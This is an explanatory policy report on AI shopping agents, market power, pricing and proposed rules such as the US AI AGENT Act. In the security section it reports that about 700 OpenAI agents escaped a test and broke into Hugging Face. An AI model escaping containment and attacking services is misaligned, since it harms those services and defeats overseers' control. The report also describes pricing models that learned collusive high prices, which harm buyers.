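Adding platforms didn't always lead to better purchases. When the number rose from six to 24, the right product was available more often, but the share of shoppers who bought it fell by 13 percentage points because it had to compete with many more products for three places on the agent's shortlist. Making the list longer barely helped, because the extra places were at the bottom and shoppers mostly ignored them.

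Zheng and colleagues prove that access to more platforms can leave users worse off for a while. Suppose a user's usual platform offers products worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent adds nine more platforms. One of these offers products worth 1, and the other eight offer products worth 0. If all ten platforms claim to be perfect, the user gets an average value of at most 0.3 from the first five purchases, because the agent has to learn from bad purchases which claims are false.

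Agents can eventually solve the problem of exaggerated claims by keeping a record of past claims. In one simulation, agents that kept such a record left the average user better off than staying on one platform, though about a third of users still lost out. In another, which used Amazon product data, the record reduced the harm from exaggerated claims, but searching more platforms had no clear overall benefit. The other platforms in that simulation had less to offer, so users gained less from finding their products.

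### High prices without an agreement

Varian's model treats each round of pricing separately, but real shops compete every day and can react to one another. These reactions can keep prices high even if every buyer has an agent.

Suppose two shops both charge $100 for a kettle and share the customers equally, so each earns $50 per buyer on average. One of them could cut its price to $99 and take every sale. But if the other then started a price war that pushed the price down to cost, the first shop would gain $49 once and lose $50 in every later round. A shop that expects this has good reason to keep charging $100, even if the two never discuss it.

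Pricing software can make it easier for shops to avoid competing on price. It can detect a rival's price cut within minutes and match it, so the shop that cuts first has little time to profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned through trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, and to punish a rival that undercut them before gradually returning to high prices. Nobody had programmed them to do this or given them a way to communicate.

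Language models may not need much trial and error to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models that set prices for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. This is a reason to be cautious about prompts that tell a pricing agent only to maximise long-term profit. But the markets were small simulations and the models are now old, so the results don't show how often current pricing agents would reach such prices among hundreds of sellers.

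Buyers' agents could also make it harder for sellers to keep prices high. If a shop offers an agent a private discount, its rivals can't see the price cut and so can't retaliate. Prices that every agent and seller can see may therefore help sellers coordinate as well as helping buyers compare offers.

### What real markets can tell us so far

The best evidence that easier comparison lowers prices comes from older technology. Brown and Goolsbee (2002) studied life insurance as comparison websites spread in the United States, and estimated that the growth of the internet had lowered prices by 8% to 15%. They also found that differences between prices first grew and then shrank as more people used the sites, which Armstrong notes fits Varian's model. But an agent's biases matter more than a comparison site's, because an agent may choose for its users instead of showing them a list of prices.

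Huang and Xiao cite a 2025 field experiment by Lu and colleagues that comes closer to today's agents. A digital shopping assistant showed people the full price in an online marketplace, which eliminated most of what they would have overpaid because of fees revealed late in the purchase. This is good evidence that such a tool can help the person using it, but it doesn't show how sellers would respond if millions of people had one.

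The most relevant evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that stations that appeared to adopt such software increased their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition. However, the software was not based on language models, and the researchers had to infer which stations used it.

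No comparable study of consumer agents is possible yet, because they buy too little. Agents accounted for about 0.05% of online spending over the Black Friday weekend of 2026. In Varian's example, the average price would fall by five cents if an extra 0.05% of buyers compared prices, and by less if some of them had done so before. Travel is probably the first place to look for an effect, since it makes up about a third of agents' spending and airlines and hotels change their prices often.

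## Which companies could control agents' access to users and services?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the AI assistants with by far the most users. The company behind a popular agent can decide which shops its users see. The owner of a phone's operating system or a messaging service can also decide which agents reach its users, and large online shops can decide which agents may use their sites. Google holds several of these positions.

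France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, consulted about 40 companies and other organisations for *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the most thorough study of the subject. The opinion is advisory, so it identifies risks without finding that anyone broke the law. Many of its warnings come from respondents with something to gain, such as small AI developers complaining about large ones. The opinion also predates Muse and Dots.

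### What the 84% measures

The opinion puts the three companies' combined share of the worldwide AI agent sector at more than 84% in May 2026. The figure comes from a press report of data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%, which add up to 84.4%.

These are shares of users. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports each service's monthly users, and dividing that number by the service's share gives about 2.4 billion in every case. Sensor Tower therefore seems to have calculated the shares from the sum of all the services' users, which would count someone who used both ChatGPT and Gemini in May twice.

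The Autorité de la concurrence also uses "AI agent" broadly enough to include assistants that only answer questions, so the 84% mostly describes chatbots. The shares are very different for agents that buy things. The last column gives those agents' shares of orders in the week before Cyber Monday at shops served by Forter, a fraud-detection company.

| Company | Monthly users of its assistant, May 2026 | Share of assistant users | Share of agents' orders, November 2026 |
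|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 20% |
| Google | 662 million | 27.7% | 2% |
| Anthropic | 245 million | About 10.3% | None listed |
| Meta | Not given | Part of the remaining 15.6% | 53% |
| xAI | Not given | Part of the remaining 15.6% | 19% |

Forter's data are also too limited to rank companies reliably, but they show that a company can answer questions for hundreds of millions of people while very few let it shop for them. A regulator that looked only at the 84% figure would have missed the company whose agent placed the most orders.

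### Why entering is easier than growing

A new agent provider doesn't have to train its own model. It can rent one through a programming interface. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models, and Google's offers more than 200. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on its own computers. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to train all the models they need, use other companies' models in their assistants.

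A company that rents the model behind its agent depends on the supplier, which can raise the price, change the model or forbid customers to use the model's output to build a competitor. Governments can also block access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A French company whose agent relied on Fable 5 would have had to find another model immediately. Using several suppliers reduces this risk, but the company must then test its agent on each model.

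Growing is harder because a new company needs users, and established companies already have them. More than seven in ten French smartphone owners use Android, on which Google can preinstall Gemini. Microsoft can put its Copilot assistant in Word and Excel, and Meta owns WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that the main obstacle was often access to these channels rather than model quality.

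More users also bring more data. The provider can learn from their requests and corrections where its agent fails, then improve it and attract still more users. Google has a further advantage because its search engine is very good at finding and ranking recent information. Wealthy companies can also buy access to good sources. Meta reportedly pays tens of millions of dollars a year to license News Corp's journalism.

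Newcomers often have to buy computing power from their competitors. Anthropic gets capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok agents, and from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all have their own agents. These suppliers earn money from Anthropic's growth, so they have a reason to keep serving it, but they could favour their own agents if capacity became scarce.

### Who owns the default

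A pre-installed agent reaches people who would not have looked for one. It may also get more access to the phone than a downloaded app, such as the ability to start when the user says its name or to use the phone's sensors and notifications. If the company that owns the operating system gives this access to its own agent but refuses it to comparable rivals, the company may be self-preferencing, or favouring its own products on a service it controls.

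Apple's dealings with OpenAI show that being built into a phone doesn't guarantee an AI service users. In 2024 the two companies agreed to build ChatGPT into Siri. The owner of xAI sued in 2025, alleging that the deal was exclusive and shut other assistants out of the iPhone. But by May 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI was unhappy with how little exposure Apple had given ChatGPT. Apple had meanwhile agreed to use Google's Gemini models for a new version of Siri, and it reportedly planned to open Siri to other AI services.

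Apple could do all this without a leading model of its own, because it decides what appears on the iPhone and how prominently. A place on a phone is valuable to an agent provider only while the phone's maker wants to promote the provider's agent. Samsung has used the same power to help a smaller company, Perplexity, by letting people call it up by saying "Hey Plex".

Including an agent in a product people already pay for is convenient for them, since they don't have to switch apps to use it. But one respondent to the French consultation feared that office software companies would give their agents away until rivals had left the market, then charge a lot for them. This would work only if new rivals couldn't enter the market after prices rose. Cheap access to models makes it easier for them to enter, but they would still have difficulty finding users.

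### Meta's rivals on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could message other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp just as they could message a travel agent. Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the European Commission, recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that they could choose ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

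On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for WhatsApp Business Solution, the service that companies use to message their customers. The terms excluded providers whose main service was AI. They took full effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and the Commission opened its own investigation. In February 2026, the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections setting out its case against the company, and warned that it might have to intervene before the investigation ended.

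In March, Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026), Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. On 15 April the Commission sent further objections, treating the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that the Commission also extended its case to Italy, and a hearing followed on 5 May.

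A fee can work like a ban. Suppose that each month a free assistant earns $0.30 per user and sends each user 200 messages. A fee of half a cent per message would cost its provider $1 per user, so the provider would lose $0.70 a month on each one. Charging Meta AI the same fee wouldn't make the competition fair, because Meta would be paying itself.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp. According to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*, Meta had five working days to readmit them on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It must keep them on WhatsApp until the Commission reaches a final decision.

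Orders of this kind, known as interim measures, are unusual. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls them one of the Commission's most powerful but historically underused tools. EU law allows them during an investigation to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission (2026) concluded that Meta's conduct breaks the competition rules "at first sight", a lower standard than it must meet to win the case. Ribera justified acting early by saying that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (quoted in EUbusiness, *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*).

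The order leaves open whether Meta abused a dominant position. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the main investigation as ongoing, and the French opinion still treated it as unfinished in mid-July. Under its own terms, the order is still in force unless the Commission has since decided the case or withdrawn the order, or a court has suspended it.

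The Commission's case seems stronger for small assistants than for large ones. ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users, so OpenAI can reach people without WhatsApp. Luzia and Poke are much less likely to persuade people to install another app. The case also matters more than it did in June, because people can now use Muse through WhatsApp. If Meta could exclude rivals, its own agent would be the only one available in an app that many people open every day.

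WhatsApp and Amazon both keep rival agents out, which stops those agents from reaching users through WhatsApp or shopping on Amazon. An agent can still operate without access to one of them, but a small provider shut out of both would have trouble finding customers and would have less to offer the ones it found.

### When an agent's memory stays behind

People who switch agents lose much of the information the old one has gathered about them. Anthropic began promoting a partial remedy in March 2026. Claude gives the user a prompt to paste into ChatGPT or another assistant, which replies with a summary of the information it has about them. The user then pastes that summary into Claude. Google soon offered a very similar feature for Gemini in France.

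These tools help Anthropic and Google win customers from their rivals, so both have a reason to keep improving them. But the Autorité de la concurrence points out that the old provider could instruct its assistant to refuse the request. The tools also suit people who switch permanently better than people who use two agents. Someone who uses Claude for work and Muse for shopping would have to copy the description again whenever one of them learned something useful.

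A written description also can't reconnect the user's accounts or restore the agent's permissions, so a shopping agent would be hard to leave even if the new provider got a perfect copy of its memory.

Automatic repeat orders could also make it harder for people to switch products. Suppose an agent picks a brand of coffee filters because the seller pays a commission, and the filters cost $2 more than an equally good brand. If the agent reorders them every month without checking alternatives, the user overpays by $24 a year, and the agent might never consider a new brand with a lower price. Comparing brands every few months would solve much of this problem, and agents can do that far more easily than people can.

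### Who governs the protocols?

A shared commerce protocol should make it harder for one company to control agents' access to shops, because any agent and any merchant can use it. But a company that controls the protocol could change it to suit its own agent, or impose conditions on merchants and payment companies. Most of those who discussed protocols with the Autorité de la concurrence feared that a dominant company, or a small group that included one, would take control of them.

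Publishing the code offers limited protection. Anyone can copy and modify Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), but a shop gains little from a version that Gemini doesn't use.

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside software and data. By the end of 2025, MCP had more than 10,000 active servers, which are programs that let agents use a service. Anthropic then gave the protocol to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software. Competitors can therefore build on MCP with less fear that Anthropic will change it to favour Claude.

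The two main shopping protocols also differ in how merchants join. A shop that uses UCP publishes its own profile, whereas merchants have to apply to join OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and regularly send in their catalogues. OpenAI could use the application step to keep out fraudsters, but also to turn away a competitor. The French opinion describes no such step for UCP, though Google still decides which participating shops Gemini recommends.

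No protocol has become the standard yet, and at the shops Forter serves, agents still place most orders through ordinary web pages. Controlling a protocol would matter much more if large shops closed their web pages to agents and accepted agents' orders only through that protocol.

### How agents decide which shops people see

The Autorité de la concurrence tested where assistants get their shopping advice by asking ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions and 200 follow-up questions about electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport. For 100 questions about transport, ChatGPT cited 42 different websites and Gemini 112. For 50 questions about accommodation, ChatGPT cited 152 websites and Gemini 276.

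The two assistants also relied on different sources. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87% of the questions about finding a product. Gemini used the price-comparison site Idealo in 87% of its answers to follow-up questions asking for specific offers. The regulator cautions that these results have no statistical significance. Still, they suggest that a shop's chances of reaching a customer can depend on which assistant the customer uses and on what people have written about the shop elsewhere.

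Assistants typically show only a few offers, often about three, while the first page of a search engine has around ten links. A shop ranked eighth would appear on that page but not in the assistant's answer. The user can ask for more options, but has to think to ask. However, one agent provider argued that agents give small merchants a fairer chance because they can match an unusual request with a little-known shop.

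Providers could also use this power to favour their own services. Google has built YouTube Music into Gemini, and OpenAI lets companies such as Spotify and Booking.com offer apps inside ChatGPT. Neither arrangement is evidence of abuse, but a provider that launched its own travel service could reject Booking.com's app or make it harder to find. Providers assured the regulator that adverts don't influence their answers, but the inquiry found no similar assurance about partnerships.

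Agents send French online shops less than 5% of their traffic today. The Autorité de la concurrence's summary of its opinion gives an estimate of 20% to 25% by 2030. This is more of an industry guess than a forecast by the regulator, because the full opinion attributes a figure of almost 25% to some of the companies that answered the consultation. Even at 25%, agents would probably matter less than search engines do now, since unpaid search results brought French online shops about 39% of their traffic in the first half of 2024, while 48% came directly. But these figures count visits, so they could miss purchases that an agent completes without sending anyone to the shop's website.

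Power depends largely on which side can do without the other. Amazon can do without Muse, but a little-known tea farm can't. Muse would be more useful with Amazon's products, while losing one tea farm would make little difference to it. Small merchants that depend on a large agent, and small agents that depend on a large platform, therefore face the greatest risks.

### Why control may not last

OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three largest providers without owning a phone operating system, a messaging service or a search engine. OpenAI benefited from being first. Anthropic reached people through other companies' products, including Slack, Microsoft 365 and, through a browser extension, Chrome. Leaders can also lose market share quickly. ChatGPT had more than half of assistant users until January 2026, but 46.4% by the end of May.

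Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from agents whose owners already reach many users. Gemini, one of the services that gained on ChatGPT, can be distributed through Android. Muse, a new entrant, was placing half of agents' orders at Forter's shops within three months, but it belongs to a company with billions of users. Instinct, a newer agent that placed 6% of those orders, is better evidence that other companies can compete.

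Many people use several assistants, and free versions make this easy. Assistants also lack the direct network effects that protect social networks. People have a good reason to stay on WhatsApp if their friends use it, but ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to someone because their friends use it. Agents may be harder to combine than chatbots, though. Two agents managing the same mailbox, for example, might both answer the same email.

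Open-weight models also limit the power of the companies that rent out models. The best open-weight models come close to the leading closed models and often beat older versions, so an agent provider facing a steep price rise can threaten to switch to one. Reaching users is a harder problem for the provider, and open-weight models don't help with it.

Agents can also weaken today's dominant platforms. Someone who starts shopping on Amazon may never see a better offer elsewhere, but an agent can compare Amazon with hundreds of small shops. Meta and OpenAI have good reason to build agents that do this, since neither depends on a large shop of its own.

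The Autorité de la concurrence sees a real opportunity for newcomers in agentic commerce because no company had secured a dominant position by July 2026, but it warns that this opportunity could disappear quickly. Several of today's agent providers could offer a new service to billions of existing users overnight, which no company could do when online shopping began.

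## What rules have been proposed, and what would each one fix?

The most ambitious proposal is the AI AGENT Act, a US bill that would require the largest online platforms to admit registered agents and require those agents to act in their users' interests. Regulators in France and the UK would rather start by enforcing existing laws. Most proposed rules would make agents more trustworthy or easier to replace, but only a right of access would directly help an agent that a shop has blocked.

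Suppose a company with ten employees sells a shopping agent for $5 a month. It has 20,000 users and takes no commission from merchants. A shop with 80 million US customers blocks the agent, calls it a security risk and offers its own agent. The table shows what each proposed rule could do for the company.

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Who would enforce it | Effect on the blocked company |
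|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Platforms shut out rival agents | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under the US bill | The shop must admit the agent or justify its refusal |
| Registration | Shops can't tell safe agents from dangerous ones | The FTC, with help from independent certifiers | It gets a credential, but at a cost |
| Duty of loyalty | Agents favour whoever pays their provider | The FTC | Little, because it takes no commissions |
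| Limits on data use | Providers exploit what their agents see | The FTC | The shop has a weaker privacy argument for the block |
| Portability | Users lose their agent's memory when they switch | Nobody yet, in most cases | It can win users more easily, but they still can't use it at the shop |
| Open standards | One company controls how agents and shops connect | Mostly voluntary | It can connect to many shops cheaply, if they admit it |
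| Existing law | Deception, misuse of data and abuse of market power | Consumer, data and competition regulators | It can complain, but has to prove its case |

### How far the AI AGENT Act has got

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It has no other listed sponsor and went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill will lapse if both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

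Warner has been trying to open up large platforms since 2019. LegisTrack's *ACCESS Act of 2025* summarises a bill he introduced in May 2025 with a Republican and another Democrat. The bill would let users of large communications platforms take their data elsewhere and authorise a third party to manage their accounts. The AI AGENT Act extends this idea to shops, financial services and AI.

The details below come from the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main parts in the July bill, but smaller points may have changed.

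### A right to enter

The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Their users could authorise an agent to shop, post or change account settings "on the same terms as a user". Each platform would have to maintain an interface that agents could use on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If it connected its own agent to its services, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

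The small company's dispute with the shop would go like this:

1. The company registers with the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency.
2. The shop refuses access because the agent doesn't meet its security standards, which it must have filed publicly. It sends the company its reasons and the FTC a report.
3. The company gets 14 days to fix the problem. The shop can keep the agent out until the company shows that it meets the standards.
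4. If the shop still refuses, the company can appeal. The FTC can grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or the shop's evidence didn't support it.

This is much better than no right to an explanation, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision. The company earns $100,000 a month. If its costs are $80,000, it starts losing money once more than a fifth of its users leave because the agent can't use their favourite shop. It could go out of business even if it wins the appeal. Allowing temporary access during an appeal, unless the shop can show a serious danger, would reduce this risk.

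The shop could also charge for heavy use, but its fees would have to be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The company could ask the FTC to review them. That review matters because a high fee can have the same effect as a ban, as the European Commission argued about WhatsApp. Risk is also much harder to price than computing.

The bill would leave part of the conflict over Comet and Muse unresolved. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it envisages a separate interface for agents and doesn't address those that operate a website through a browser as the user would. A shop might therefore open the new interface and still block browser agents. Enforcement could also be difficult, as the EU has struggled to enforce similar requirements against Apple and Meta (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*).

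### Does wider access weaken security?

A new interface gives attackers another way in, and a flaw in it could expose many customers' accounts at once. When introducing the bill, Warner cited a break-in that month at the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents. Those agents had escaped from a test and weren't working for consumers, so the incident is weak evidence of how often shopping agents cause harm. But it does show that agents can attack a service in far greater numbers than human intruders could.

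But a separate interface can also improve security, because the shop would know which agent it was dealing with and could cut it off. Shops often lack this information today. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots. Arkose classified 77.4% of agents' sessions as legitimate, but 97.7% of those carried no verified information about the agent or the person it represented.

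Out of 1,000 sessions, 774 would be legitimate, but only about 18 of those would have a verified identity. A shop that admitted only verified agents would therefore turn away about 756 legitimate sessions, while one that admitted every agent would let in 226 that Arkose didn't classify as legitimate. These figures depend on Arkose's classification, and the company benefits if shops worry about agents. Still, they suggest that requiring agents to identify themselves and shops to admit those that do could work better than total openness or a general ban.

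Identifying an agent doesn't stop prompt injection, so the interface also needs limits on what an agent can do, such as requiring the customer to confirm a password change. The draft would let platforms set necessary security standards and let the FTC narrow agents' access in sensitive settings. Security is a good reason for such conditions, but it only weakly supports letting a shop with its own agent make the final decision about competitors' access.

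### Registration can help small firms or shut them out

Under the draft, an agent provider would have to register before its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, and it or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Certification would create a presumption that the provider complied with its duties, though others could challenge this. The FTC could also remove providers that broke the rules.

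It isn't clear whether an agent could operate during those 180 days. If it could, a dishonest provider might have six months to exploit its users. Otherwise, an honest newcomer would lose six months of business while established agents kept serving customers.

Compliance would also cost small providers more per user. Suppose, for illustration, that security tests, record-keeping and certification cost $300,000 a year. That is 3 cents per user for a provider with 10 million users, but $15 per user for the small company, a quarter of what each user pays in a year. A large provider would probably spend more in total, but much of the work is the same for one user as for a million.

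The draft exempts smaller platforms from its access rules but has no similar exemption for smaller agent providers. Even someone who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider, so a person would have to register with a federal agency before using the open-source agent OpenClaw to order groceries through a large shop's interface.

Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. A registry would let an agency under more political control decide which AI agents can use the largest platforms.

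But registration has helped small firms before. Goodman compares the bill to the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, which made US telephone companies let customers connect other companies' devices. AT&T responded by requiring special protective equipment, and in the 1970s regulators replaced this requirement with a registration scheme. Manufacturers could then sell approved phones without AT&T's permission. A registry for agents could do the same for the small company, if approval is quick and cheap and the shop has to accept it.

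Matching the requirements to the risk is one way to keep the cost down. An agent that only fills a shopping basket needs less scrutiny than one that moves money. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), companies have asked UK regulators for similar rules that focus on outcomes and vary with an agent's autonomy.

### What the duty of loyalty would cover

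The draft would bar an agent from benefiting itself at its user's expense, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. The FTC would enforce these rules and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A provider that imposed small losses on millions of people could therefore face a large fine.

An agent that booked a $200 hotel for the commission when an equally good one cost $185 would probably breach this duty. If both hotels cost $200, the case would depend on whether a secret commission went against the user's reasonable expectations. The draft has two gaps that would be easy to close: unlike the Stanford proposal, it doesn't expressly require providers to disclose commissions, and it refers to benefits for the agent, although the money goes to the provider.

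Disloyalty is harder to prove. The draft requires a record of every action, but a record that an agent bought the more expensive kettle doesn't show why it did. Goodman points out that a plausible but mistaken guess about a user's wishes may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing. Nobody can yet reliably explain an agent's reasoning, so regulators would also need to test agents with commissions switched on and off.

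### Limits on using data

The draft would bar providers from using data from errands for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users couldn't waive this protection, even with explicit consent. Meta would therefore probably have to stop training its models on much of the data Muse accesses on covered platforms, even if users opted in. The Stanford proposal is less strict because it allows other uses with informed consent.

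Davis Wright Tremaine expects such limits to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. The small company already charges a subscription, so it might gain an advantage over competitors that rely on advertising, but it couldn't freely use failed errands to improve its agent. People who can't afford a subscription might also lose access to free agents. A narrow exception for fixing errors, with names and account details removed, seems better than a complete ban on learning from errands.

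### Taking an agent's memory along

In its one-page summary of the *AI AGENT Act*, Senator Mark Warner's office promises that users will be able to change agents freely. The draft does this mainly by letting the new agent use the same platforms. It does not clearly require the old provider to hand over the agent's memory, although losing that memory is often what makes switching difficult.

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that users be able to switch without losing much information or functionality. This is advice to companies, so nobody can enforce it directly. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital platforms, already lets users send their data from certain services to a company they choose. A user could give the small company's agent their past orders this way, but the agent still couldn't place new ones.

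According to Goodman, a US rule that let people keep their phone numbers increased competition between mobile networks. An agent's memory is harder to transfer than a phone number because each provider may organise it differently. The memory can also include information about friends and relatives, and a criminal who posed as a new agent could obtain a detailed description of a household. Portability rules would therefore need strong identity checks and a common format.

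### Open standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, could help to provide a common format. The draft gives NIST 180 days to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist, for services such as messaging, shopping and personal finance. These protocols and standards would also cover limited permissions, instant withdrawal of consent and records that others can audit. Open protocols would have to be free from licence fees and patent restrictions.

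Large platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline. A platform could finish its design and then find that it didn't match the standard.

The Autorité de la concurrence wants companies to develop standards for agentic commerce openly, so that no dominant company gains too much control. Large companies have an advantage in this process because they can afford to send engineers to every meeting, and newcomers have to follow rules they didn't help write. If NIST endorsed a protocol that Google or OpenAI already used, it would save time but could strengthen that company's position. For a small company, even an imperfect standard is probably cheaper than building a separate connection for every shop.

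### France and the UK start with existing law

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends fully enforcing current rules, trying non-binding measures such as guidance before passing new laws, and making any new rules at EU level. It reports that most contributors to its consultation preferred a stable legal framework, partly because agents change faster than lawmakers can act. Many of those contributors are companies that would have to follow new rules, so their preference is unsurprising. But their point about speed is a good one, because Muse and Dots both appeared after the Autorité's opinion and changed the market within weeks.

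The French regulator also wants the European Commission's review of the DMA to consider online marketplaces that distribute AI models. If the Commission brought these marketplaces under the Act, the regulator would want agent developers to have guaranteed access to them and fair visibility on them. This could help the small company rent a model or find business customers, but it wouldn't make the shop let the company's agent in.

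On 30 October 2026, the UK's data, finance, communications and competition regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four will work together. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect from companies (DRCF, 2026). In it, they complain that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). A week later, the finance regulator published its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026).

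Guidance can work well when a regulator can also impose penalties. In *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a UK submission to the OECD, the CMA says it sent advisory letters to 54 companies that publish reviews, and 90% then improved their policies. The CMA had recently gained the power to fine companies directly, and in another case it fined the owner of two driving schools £4.2 million over hidden fees. Fake reviews and hidden fees are easier to spot than an agent's bias, so the same approach may work less well against agents that steer users.

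Existing law also has gaps. In April, the UK regulators' forum said that agents were outpacing oversight and making liability, consent and user control less clear, MLex reports. The data regulator has called for evidence to help it write a statutory code on agents. According to Neely, the regulator also concedes that the way developers train models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law.

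Consumer law offers the blocked company little help because it doesn't generally require a shop to admit an agent. Competition law could help if the company proved that the shop was dominant and had abused its position. Regulators can sometimes act within months, as they did in the WhatsApp case, but a ten-person company can't count on that.

Loosemore wants the UK government to set separate rules for public services. If a shop blocks someone's agent, they can buy from another shop, but if their agent can't use a government website, they can't apply to another government. Mistakes can also be more serious, for example if an agent enters the wrong income on a benefits claim.

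### Who has reason to object

Platforms would have to build an interface for their competitors and secure it. Amazon argues that businesses should decide for themselves whether to deal with agents. It could also lose advertising income, which customers have little reason to protect, and fees limited to the cost and risk of access wouldn't replace that income.

Agent providers would gain access to platforms but lose some ways of making money. Meta, which provides the agent Muse, would also be covered as a platform because Facebook and Instagram easily exceed the 50-million threshold. The bill could give Muse access to Amazon's shop, but Meta would have to let other companies' agents into its social networks and accept limits on how it used Muse's data.

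Consumer advocates have asked for parts of the bill, and the Open Markets Institute supports fiduciary duties for agents. But *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, includes endorsements only for other bills in Warner's package. The lack of endorsements doesn't show that consumer groups oppose this bill, though they would have good reason to ask for changes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft doesn't allocate losses when an agent acts without authority. It would only set up a working group to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, and the group would consider harm to businesses and the government, not to users. Someone whose agent bought the wrong train tickets would still have no clear right to a refund.
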